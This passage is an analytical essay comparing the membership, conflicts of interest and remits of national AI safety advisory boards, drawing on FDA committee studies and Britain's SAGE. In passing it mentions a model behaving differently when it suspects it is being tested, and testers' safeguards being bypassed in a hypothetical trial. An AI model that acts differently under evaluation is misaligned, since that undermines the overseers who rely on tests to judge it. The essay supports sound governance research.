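The NSABB's way of reporting disagreement would also be easy to copy. Its members had seen unpublished data and received a classified briefing, yet they published the vote and both sides' reasons. An AI board could do the same without revealing a company's secrets or the contents of a dangerous test.

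## What each kind of member adds and what it costs

AI boards have published too little advice for anyone to measure how their membership affects it. Other fields offer more evidence. Researchers have analysed thousands of votes by American drug advisory committees, a public inquiry has examined how scientists advised the British government on Covid-19, and a few experiments have compared mixed groups of health professionals with groups from a single profession.

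### Security officials

An intelligence chief can tell a board things that no other member knows. Researchers may find that a model can plan an attack on a power company's network, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know whether a hostile group is preparing one. The chief can also act on what the board learns. After hearing about a dangerous result, the head of a signals intelligence agency can have staff warn the power company, which is a more direct response than the memo a professor might write.

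Classified knowledge makes a board less open, because members cannot publish what they hear in briefings and outsiders cannot check it. Serving officials answer to ministers and may have helped make the policy under review. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may want to use a model that is good at hacking, and so prefer the board to say little about it.

In 2020 there was a public argument in Britain about officials on an advisory group. SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, is a group of scientists who advise ministers in a crisis, and the government at first kept attendees' names secret. In April the Guardian named 23 of them, including two political advisers, Dominic Cummings and Ben Warner. Cummings, the Prime Minister's most senior aide, had taken an active part in several meetings, according to The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020). Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE,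 could not rule out that Cummings was giving the Prime Minister his own opinion of the science, but said that he himself gave the official account.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports in the media about SAGE*, Chris Tyler of University College London called the SAGE model "excellent" but wanted the government to publish the membership and minutes. CRASSH's *Independent SAGE and their continued quest for transparency* describes how other scientists formed a rival group, Independent SAGE, which held its discussions online without ministers.

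In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), the chair of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, did not object to officials attending SAGE meetings. Participants debated the science, while observers from government could ask a question or clarify a point. Hallett thought this kept the debate to a manageable size and let departments hear the evidence for themselves. She also said decision-makers should still rely on the minutes and papers rather than an observer's memory.

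The inquiry also heard that scientists had known too little about what ministers wanted. John Edmunds, who modelled infectious diseases, said his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he did not know whether they were politically acceptable. Hallett proposed explaining the government's aims to the scientists better. An official in the room could have done that, but could also have told them that a lockdown was out of the question, which might have delayed the modelling further. Edmunds's evidence therefore supports having officials explain policy at the start more strongly than it supports having them stay for the whole discussion.

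The American biosecurity board seats officials without a vote, an arrangement that would suit AI boards too. Security officials could brief the members and answer questions, then leave before the members settled their advice. The board could publish which agencies attended without revealing what they disclosed. Members would still find it hard to challenge a claim whose sources they could not see. This is less of a problem with political advisers like Cummings, who rarely know secret facts about the science.

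### AI researchers

At least some members need to be able to tell a good test from a bad one. A model's score can depend on how the testers word their requests, which tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow. Members who don't know this may take a low score as proof of safety even if the testers did not try very hard.

Many of the people who know AI best have worked for AI companies, advised them or owned their shares. Researchers have studied whether ties like these change the advice that outside experts give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. These experts sit on committees that vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, and they must disclose their financial interests to the agency.

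*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, a study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, covered 221 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one adviser declared a conflict at 73 percent of them. In the split votes among 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a product, advisers with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to favour the drug, but removing them would not have changed the result of any meeting. Oddly, the link was clear only for advisers with ties to the drugmaker's competitors, and the study found no significant effect for ties to the drugmaker itself.

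The same paper describes a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, held after its sample ended, where conflicts mattered much more. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, while those without conflicts cast 56 percent. Without the advisers who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

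A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), covered 1,379 members and 15,739 individual votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) from those who also had ties to its competitors. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means members with such ties had higher odds of voting for the sponsor.

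| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests only in the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Interests in both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

The second result is small enough to be due to chance. Experts who work for several companies may not depend on any of them, or they may be hired by several companies because their judgement is already independent. The study also cannot show that an advisory seat caused the very high figure in the last row, because companies may choose advisers who already like their products.

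Excluding everyone with a conflict can deprive a committee of expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and colleagues, 2019) examines FDA committees after Congress in effect barred members with conflicts. The members' average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval went up, which Congress had not intended. Conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were weakly linked to voting for approval, but under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for it. The study in the medical association's journal describes a committee that assessed a diabetes drug's effects on the heart without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict.

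*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts were linked to their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. A review of clinical guideline panels, cited in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, found that conflicts were associated with 26 percent more favourable recommendations, but the margin of error included no effect.

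AI boards differ from FDA committees in ways that limit how far these lessons apply. An FDA member usually votes on one company's product, so a member with ties to a competitor may be inclined to vote against it. An AI board often advises on testing standards that would affect every developer, so a researcher's ties to three developers may all favor weak standards. FDA members also vote on specific questions, which makes their votes possible to study, but a study of votes would not detect an AI board member keeping an awkward subject off the agenda.

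Bias can also come from sources other than money. Britain's food regulator, the FSA, recognises that advisers' experiences and values shape their views. During the pandemic, researchers from two London universities dominated SAGE's modelling group. Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol, told the Covid-19 inquiry that this made its advice "less robust". Many members of the European panel already know one another, so it faces a similar risk.

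The FDA's waiver system is a reasonable compromise. The agency can let a member with a conflict take part if it needs them, but it must publish the nature and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the FDA sent members 496 invitations to 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs between 2018 and 2025. Members were recused 15 times, and one received a waiver, for shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms. An AI board could use waivers to keep a researcher whose skills it could not replace. It would also need to publish how it judges conflicts. The FDA had not done this when GAO reported, more than 13 years after a law required guidance.

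### Doctors and other domain practitioners

Doctors can bring two kinds of knowledge to an AI board, and a doctor with one kind could not easily supply the other. The first is about how people use AI in medical care. A GP sees patients who have already asked a chatbot about their symptoms, and can tell the board whether they believed it and whether it delayed their treatment. The second is about disease and biological threats, such as how a virus spreads or which laboratory steps a novice would get wrong. Britain's 2023 board had a GP for the first kind, while the European panel has doctors who moved into biosecurity.

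Knowledge of disease also spans several specialities, as the dispute over SAGE showed. Vallance argued that public health was well enough represented because at least four people from Public Health England, the government's health protection agency, came to every meeting. Allyson Pollock, a public health doctor, replied that most of them were microbiologists. She considered microbiologists vital, but said that public health doctors train to track outbreaks and stop them spreading in a community. On an AI board, a microbiologist could judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, and a public health doctor could judge how many people might fall ill if someone followed it.

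Practitioners are useful because they know how people behave outside a test. Researchers might measure whether a chatbot gives the right diagnosis, while a GP would ask whether a frightened patient would describe the symptoms correctly. Teachers, lawyers and social workers could raise similar questions about their own fields.

Practitioners tend to favour what they do themselves. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies of individual members of medical panels and 30 that compared whole groups. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than doctors who did not. People whose work had to meet performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others. A doctor who uses an AI tool every day might therefore be too generous to it, and one whose employer uses AI to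 monitor staff might be too harsh.

Patient and consumer representatives may have company ties too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these ties changed any votes. Still, AI boards should ask civil society members who funds their organisations, just as they ask researchers about consultancies.

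Adding a seat for every missing field would make a board too large. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that including every possible group would have left SAGE "impossibly large" and given members less chance to challenge the science. Hallett accepted this risk but still wanted a better mix of expertise. The Scottish government's Covid-19 group, for example, had no expert in ethics or health economics. Vallance admitted that organisers tended to pick scientists they already knew, and Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SAGE's behavioural group, said there had been no time to search more widely.

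Hallett recommended that the government keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls. The UK Government (2026) replied that it already had a register and would improve it, but it promised only to "explore" open calls because of the work involved in assessing applicants. An AI board could keep a similar list of specialists and invite them for single items. It should also record which question each doctor is there to answer, so that nobody assumes a GP can advise on biological weapons.

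### Investors and company heads

A new AI safety body has to hire scarce engineers, buy computing power and produce results before the technology changes. Start-up investors have spent years judging whether small teams can do this, and they often know whom to hire. Company heads know what their firms plan to release and can order changes within them, as the American homeland security board hoped its members would.

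Investors and company heads can profit from a seat on the board. An investor who learned that a developer's model had failed a safety test could sell shares before the news came out. A company head could argue for tests that only large companies could afford, or learn about a rival's weaknesses. Even honest members would find it hard to forget what they had learned when they went back to work.

The FDA results are a reason for caution here, because members who sat on the sponsor's own advisory board had by far the highest odds of voting in the sponsor's favor, and running a company is an even closer tie. The FDA's opioid committees may include one industry representative, who has no vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the agency's commissioner announced that it would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed.

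An AI board needs to know what developers are building, so it should not exclude companies altogether. It could learn enough by hearing company heads as witnesses, as the homeland security board could have done.

Investors need different terms from other members because their help with hiring and organisation is most valuable in the first year, while their conflicts of interest last as long as they own the shares that create them. A fixed appointment of about a year, with no access to test results, would keep most of the benefit. If an investor has to see the results, the rules that Ian Hogarth accepted in Britain are a good model, especially the requirement to sell shares at a price fixed on the day the job starts.

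### Whether mixed groups give better advice

Hutchings and Raine preferred groups from several medical specialities because such groups could consider a wider range of opinions. But their review found little general evidence on how members' other characteristics affected a group's judgement. Their preference therefore rested partly on fairness and breadth, and it does not show that mixed groups are more often right.

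*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) is one of the few controlled comparisons of mixed and single-profession groups. It assigned 135 GPs and 42 mental health professionals from England to 16 groups, some mixed and some GP-only. The groups rated whether four treatments, including antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, were appropriate for patients in various situations. Mixed groups did not disagree significantly more than GP-only groups.

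Another analysis of the experiment found that the groups' ratings matched the published evidence in only 51 percent of 192 scenarios. GP-only groups matched it more often than mixed groups did, and groups that had received the research review matched it more often than those that hadn't. For an AI board, a good briefing paper might therefore matter as much as another kind of expert.

The experiment is a poor guide to AI boards in other respects. All its members worked in health care and could read the same studies, while an intelligence officer and a machine learning professor may not be allowed to see the same documents. The researchers could check the groups' answers against published trials, but nobody has equivalent evidence for how dangerous next year's models will be. With only 16 groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

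Bringing experts together may also achieve little if they do not talk to one another. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, said the group's links with the behavioural scientists were "non-existent initially". The inquiry heard that modellers, doctors and behavioural experts were working separately again during the 2022 mpox outbreak. Hallett suggested some experts should sit on more than one group.

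### The American balance rule and the British code

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view its members represent and the functions it has to perform (quoted in Truthout's *Judge blocks CDC childhood vaccine changes made by RFK Jr panel picks*). The rule does not reserve seats for particular professions. A committee of doctors, lawyers and engineers could still be unbalanced if they all held the same opinion, and a committee on virology may reasonably consist mostly of virologists.

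A recent case shows that courts can enforce the rule. In 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the American public and appointed new ones. Medical organisations sued, and in March 2026 Judge Murphy found that the new appointments broke the act. He wrote that only six of the 15 members appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines", according to California Insider's *Judge blocks appointees to RFK Jr's vaccine panel*.

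Murphy suspended 13 of the 15 appointments, though only nine members seemed to lack experience, so he was evidently judging how Kennedy had made the appointments as well as whom he had chosen. Three weeks later the government rewrote the committee's appointment process to let the secretary select its members, including the chair, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* (2026). In June the government asked an appeal court to hear the case quickly, complaining in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that Murphy's order had left the committee with too few members to meet.

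As that complaint suggests, a court can stop a minister from packing a committee, but the public may have no committee in the meantime. The rule also protects only committees the act covers, and the homeland security board on AI was exempt.

Britain's code for scientific advisory committees is guidance, and focuses more on how members should behave, for instance that they should question advice outside their own fields. Britain's nutrition committee, SACN (2023), applies the code by appointing members as individuals, even if they also belong to an interest group. The committee includes lay members and people with technical experience of industry, and officials attend as observers. Under the *Code of practice* of Britain's toxicity committee, any report belongs to the whole committee, so a GP on a board run this way would share responsibility for the board's statements about test design.

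The American rule would be better at stopping a minister from filling an AI board with allies. The British approach would help more once the board started meeting, because a board with every kind of expert gains little if each speaks only about their own field. The two would work well together, since a government could publish the range of views it wants on a board and also tell members that they may challenge anyone.

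### A hypothetical test result

Suppose a national AI safety body is testing a model two weeks before its release. The testers recruit 30 biology graduates with no laboratory experience and ask them to plan a harmless experiment that requires some of the same skills as making a biological weapon. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. Graders judge that 12 of the 15 plans written with the model would work, compared with four written without it. The director calls an urgent meeting of the advisory board because its next regular meeting would come after the release.

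The board first has to decide how serious the result is. A virologist reads the successful plans and finds that five of the 12 written with the model contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment. The other group's four plans have no such mistake. That leaves seven successful plans against four, a difference that could easily be chance with so few people, so the headline result was too alarming. The AI researcher then points out that the testers gave each graduate only one afternoon and left the model's safeguards on. Someone with a month, or a way around the safeguards, might get much more help, so the test may still have underestimated the model.

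A public health doctor can estimate what a successful attack would do, including how long hospitals might take to notice it. The security official may know whether any group is looking for this kind of help, and whether suppliers already report suspicious orders for the materials needed. The GP has little to say about the plans, but can warn that if the developer blocked every question about infections, nurses and worried parents would lose help they may already rely on.

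The investor should leave before hearing the result if their fund owns shares in the developer or a competitor, because news of a delay could be worth a lot of money. They could first explain in general terms how quickly a company can hire specialists to repeat a test. The head of a rival AI company should not attend at all.

The members would probably agree to tell the developer first, since it can postpone the release or strengthen the safeguards. The researcher may know who in the company can authorize this, but a researcher who also advises a competitor should leave contacting the company to the director. The security official can inform the intelligence agencies and suggest which allied governments need to know. The public health doctor might want to warn health authorities, but because the result is so uncertain, it would make sense to repeat the test with more people first.

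Publication is likely to divide them. The researcher would want other scientists to see the method so they could find its flaws, and the security official might prefer to publish nothing until the developer has fixed the problem. The board could recommend waiting for the fix and then announcing that a test had raised concerns about biological help, along with how many people took part and how the members voted. The GP could help explain any new restrictions to doctors and patients. The virologist would have to decide which technical details to leave out, starting with the five mistakes, because an attacker who read a list of them would know exactly what to correct.

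## How the boards compare and whether membership reveals remit

No AI board described so far could have filled every seat in that example. Britain's came closest, with security officials, AI researchers, a GP and an investor, but it had no virologist or public health doctor.

The table compares the four main boards and counts members by the posts they held when appointed. For the European panel, the shares cover only the 18 members whose posts appear in employers' announcements and public biographies.

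| | British board | Homeland Security board | Canadian safety group | European panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members announced | September 2023 | April 2024 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
| Who appoints | Not published | Secretary of Homeland Security | Innovation minister | European Commission |
| Number of members | 7 | 22 | 10 | 60 |
| Serving security officials | 3 (43%) | None | None | None of the 18 |
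| Researchers and research managers | 2 (29%) | 2 (9%) | 9 (90%) | All 18 |
| Company heads and investors | 1 (14%) | 13 (59%) | None as a main post | None of the 18 |
| Others | 1 GP (14%) | 4 civil society leaders (18%), 3 public officials (14%) | 1 civil rights fellow (10%) | None of the 18 |
| Published terms | None found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declared interests | Matt Clifford's only | No conflict review | Not published | Published for all 60 |
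| Formal powers | None known | None | None | Alerts that the AI Office must consider within two weeks |
| Public record | No minutes or advice | One voluntary framework | No minutes or summaries as of June 2026 | Accounts of meetings, but no votes |

Canada's terms of reference are detailed, covering matters from recusals to how often the group meets. Even so, outsiders know as little about the group's advice as they do about the British board's.

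The European panel is the only one of the four boards that a law requires, and the only one that can make its host take a decision. The evidence of influence is also strongest for this panel, but its legal standing may not explain that influence, because the AI Office might have listened to any group of testers after the incidents of summer 2026.

The four hosts differed most on whether to seat people from AI companies. Homeland Security gave seats to the heads of four frontier developers, and Canada accepted three researchers who were still working with Meta, Google or DeepMind. Britain's board had nobody from such a company, and the European rules forbid appointing anyone who works for one.

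No later board copied Britain's use of serving security officials. The nearest equivalent is Canada's National Council, which has a former national security adviser.

### Shared members

Yoshua Bengio has held seats on at least six advisory groups in Britain, Canada and the European Union. He joined Britain's 2023 board and later the Alignment Project's advisers. In Canada he chairs the safety group and has sat on the Advisory Council and the National Council. He is also on the European panel, and the Government of Canada lists a United Nations scientific advisory board among his roles. He chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries, according to Australia's AI Safety Institute.

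Someone with this many seats can keep a new board from repeating another's mistakes. If British testers found that a model behaved differently when it suspected a test, Bengio could suggest that the Canadian institute check for this before designing its own test. He could not pass on everything, because the European Commission has panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality and British discussions may involve secret material, but he could still tell each board which questions to ask.

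Shared members make the boards' opinions less independent of one another. If the British, Canadian and European boards all warned about loss of control in the same month, a minister might think that three groups had reached the same conclusion separately. Bengio's influence probably varies, since he has one vote in 60 on the European panel but chairs a group of ten in Canada. In 2025, Peter Kyle's case for the British institute's work on loss of control had a similar weakness, because he cited a report led by a member of the institute's own board.

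The bodies also have ties to some of the same organisations. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce named Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety as partners. Redwood's chief executive now advises the Alignment Project, and a researcher from the Center for AI Safety sits on the European panel.

The boards' civil society members also come from a small circle. Deborah Raji, of the Canadian group, is a fellow at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, whose head sat on the Homeland Security board. Raji also advises a laboratory at the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose head sat on the same board. A co-chair of the EU's Advisory Forum comes from the Center's European office. Adding civil society members therefore doesn't guarantee that a board will hear from people other boards have missed.

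### Comparing the lists with the work

The three security officials on Britain's board fit both what the Frontier AI Taskforce said at the time and what its successor did later. The Taskforce gave national security as its reason for having a board, so in September 2023 readers could learn little from the list of members that was not already in the sentence above it.

Two months later, the AI Safety Institute's founding paper set a broad remit that included bias and economic harms, but the board stayed the same. Its membership turned out to be a better guide to the institute's work than the paper was. The institute's first published results covered cyberattacks and models acting on their own but not bias, and in February 2025 the government dropped bias from the remit.

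Someone predicting the remit from the board's membership would have missed biology, though. None of the seven members had a background in it, yet the first results also covered chemistry and biology.

The forecaster would also have expected work on health care, because Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP, had a seat on the board. The AI Security Institute's website lists its research areas as cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Societal resilience concerns the spread of AI through critical sectors, which could include hospitals. The list gives only examples, but health care is not among them, and no public document connects any of the institute's work to her seat. Her appointment was a fair sign of what the Taskforce intended in September 2023, but by November the government had left public sector uses of AI to policy officials.

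The Taskforce's partners were a better guide to its work than its board members. Its first progress report announced that Trail of Bits, a security company, would help study cyber risks. ARC Evals had already tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt, and the Collective Intelligence Project was to help design tests of social effects. All three subjects have close equivalents among the institute's current research areas. This makes sense because a government brings in a partner for a particular job but may appoint board members for many other reasons.

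The Department of Homeland Security set up its board to advise on critical infrastructure, but anyone predicting that remit from the membership list would have been misled. Ten of the 22 members ran technology companies, which suggests a council on AI industry policy. Few owners of critical infrastructure had seats, even though the department's framework gave them duties.

Canada's list matches its group's remit better, though mostly the scientific part. The safety group advises on research priorities, and nine of its ten members do research or manage it. The institute's research programme has since funded projects on disinformation, companion chatbots and bias against dialects, which suits a group that includes Raji and Golnoosh Farnadi. But the group's terms of reference also include advice on standards and on how other countries govern AI, and no member works mainly in law or policy. David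 Lie has an appointment in a law faculty, but he is a computer security researcher.

The European panel fits its remit best, but this is weak evidence that membership reveals remit, because the Commission listed eight fields of expertise and then chose people who had them. Thirteen of the 18 members with known posts work in AI research and testing, and the panel's first plans stay close to the eight fields. A reader of the call for applications could have predicted most of this a year before the panel had any members.

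### Other explanations for the same lists

A board's membership may show what its host lacked more clearly than it shows the board's remit. Britain's Taskforce needed the security agencies, so it invited their officials. The US Department of Homeland Security had security staff but did not build AI, so it invited the companies that did. The European AI Office had a small evaluation unit and recruited many testers.

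Biology is the exception, since the Taskforce seems to have lacked expertise in it and still appointed no biologist to its board. Hogarth may have counted on the security officials to fill the gap, or asked biologists who declined.

A membership list contains only the people who accepted. Hogarth's report called AI researchers "some of the hardest people to hire in the world", and the most suitable biologists may have been just as hard to recruit. A record of who declined would help, because if three virologists had turned down a seat, the absence of one from the board would not be evidence of the Taskforce's priorities.

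Personal networks could also have produced much of the British list. Clifford had helped design the Taskforce, and Paul Christiano's organisation was about to become its partner. In Canada, most members already had ties to CIFAR. To tell whether members were chosen through personal networks or to suit the remit, someone would need the emails showing whether each name first came up before or after officials listed the skills they needed.

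Hogarth's report makes clear that the Bletchley summit mattered for Clifford's seat. If the whole board had existed mainly for the summit, it should have become less active soon afterwards, and the lack of any clear sign of activity since May 2024 is consistent with that. But the department dates Clifford's seat from the day after the summit ended, which is an odd starting date for an adviser needed only for the summit. A list of meetings would do much to settle whether the board existed mainly for the summit.

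Some members may have been there to reassure people. Bengio's name would matter to researchers, and a GP might comfort people who worried more about everyday harms than about catastrophes. The institute still advertises Bengio's membership but has published none of the board's advice. The best evidence against this explanation would be the papers that officials sent to members. If members saw draft test plans that were then changed, they were doing more than reassuring people, but they probably weren't if they received only invitations to launch events.

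The Taskforce also needed allies inside government. The head of GCHQ could lend it staff and vouch for it to other agencies, whatever the board discussed. The institute later hired people from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director came from GCHQ. Secondments agreed in the weeks after September 2023 would be stronger evidence that the board helped with recruitment, because by 2025 the institute was well known enough to recruit from the agencies on its own.

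The three security officials were probably appointed both because the Taskforce needed allies and because its remit included security. These reasons are hard to separate because the Taskforce needed GCHQ for work on cyberattacks. Networks and the summit better explain Clifford's appointment. Bengio and Christiano were obvious choices for almost any board on AI safety, so their presence is weak evidence of this board's remit.

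Changes over time are a better test than any single list of whether a board's membership follows its remit. If it does, a new remit should bring new members. The British institute changed its name and narrowed its remit in February 2025, but no announcement followed of a GP leaving the board or a biologist joining it. Without a current list of members, outsiders cannot tell whether the membership changed.

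### Four countries without a similar board

France, Japan, South Korea and Australia all have a public AI safety body, but their official descriptions mention no standing board like those in the table. Security agencies and outside experts take part in other ways.

**France.** The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025. Two parts of the government lead it: the general secretariat for defence and national security, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Its researchers and engineers come from four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a unit that supports digital regulators (LNE, 2025). The government set up INESIA without creating a new legal body (Campus France, *The French government creates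 a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025).

ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes work on cyberattacks, AI agents, chemical and biological knowledge, and the manipulation of information, all meant to inform the state's response to national security threats. INESIA is therefore at least as focused on security as its British counterpart. Looking for an intelligence chief on its advisory board would not have revealed this, because the security secretariat helps run the institute and so does not need a seat on a board.

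France has to bring in independent science, and it partly pays for it. Inria is starting a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported that ANSSI has also issued a tender for a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations. A paid reviewer can go deeper than a volunteer who attends a meeting every two months, but the agency chooses both the reviewer and the question. France also has a national council on AI and digital technology, the Conseil de l’intelligence artificielle et du numérique, most of whose members serve as individuals. It sends its annual report to the president, the prime minister and the minister for AI, but has no stated role in overseeing INESIA.

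**Japan.** Ministries decide policy for Japan's institute through a council led by the Cabinet Office. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) listed ten ministries and agencies as participants, including the defence ministry, the police and the national security staff. It said only that "advisors are appointed as needed". The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) added the health, agriculture and transport ministries to the list. Four national research organisations, including RIKEN, also advise the institute under a partnership agreement.

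Japan's institute has some of the heaviest security representation of any national AI safety body, but its published work consists largely of guides for companies, on subjects such as data quality, testing methods and how to appoint a chief AI officer. The security bodies may be there because Japanese ministries coordinate most national policies this way. Unlike Britain, Japan has organised work on health without giving a doctor a seat on an external board. Its institute has a healthcare group among its working groups on evaluation, which draw mainly on the private sector. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is still chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo, which gives the institute outside experience but could create a conflict of interest if its guidance affected how insurers use AI.

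South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 under Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security. Its outside partners are a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research institutes, including Naver, Kakao and Seoul National University. Kim said the institute would help companies reduce risks that could limit their competitiveness and would not regulate those companies, according to The Korea Times (2024). However, South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the institute the job of protecting people's lives and property from AI risks, according to the OECD's summary.

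The Korea AI Safety Institute's official duties also include national security. Its *AI Safety Policy* includes assessing how AI could expose weaknesses in national infrastructure, and its organisation chart assigns this work to the section for policy and international collaboration. Security officials coordinate separately. In March 2025 the deputy national security adviser chaired a meeting on AI threats with seven agencies. According to the South Korean Presidential Office, these included the National Intelligence Service and the science ministry but not the institute.

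The Korea AI Safety Institute has turned to the United States for expertise on weapons. In January 2026 about 30 of its researchers spent four days discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with 11 visitors from the United States. The visitors came from the State Department, the US testing centre and two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, according to the institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The meeting gave South Korea access to specialists of a kind that Britain's board lacked, but they left after four days and so cannot question the institute's priorities for the rest of the year.

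The Australian government planned an advisory body and then abandoned it. The 2024 budget set aside A$21.6 million for the body and the National AI Centre, which promotes AI adoption. In late 2025 officials confirmed that appointments would not go ahead. The department would instead rely on "targeted consultations" and a new A$29.9 million AI safety institute, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

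The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a briefing released under freedom of information law, planned an internal project board to set it up. Staff would follow the public service's ordinary rules on security and conflicts of interest. The institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency), the wider intelligence community and CSIRO, the national science agency. But the Department of Home Affairs leads on security and also coordinates a group on AI and synthetic biology, according to the industry department's *Keep Australians safe*.

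Australia has also reversed the usual arrangement by giving the institute's head, Kate Conroy, a seat on a panel outside the institute that reviews government agencies' higher-risk uses of AI (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The National Cyber Security Coordinator, a serving general, is also a member. A security official and an AI safety official therefore meet regularly, but to discuss how the government uses AI, not how the institute tests it.

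Australia's cancelled advisory body had no members, so its purpose can't be inferred from its membership, and politicians disagreed about what the country had lost. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, said the body was supposed to connect government with business. David Pocock, an independent senator, accused the government of repeating "industry lines" and wanted ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. The original plan had promised advice from all of these groups, so the choice of members would have shown which politician's view was closer to the body's actual purpose.
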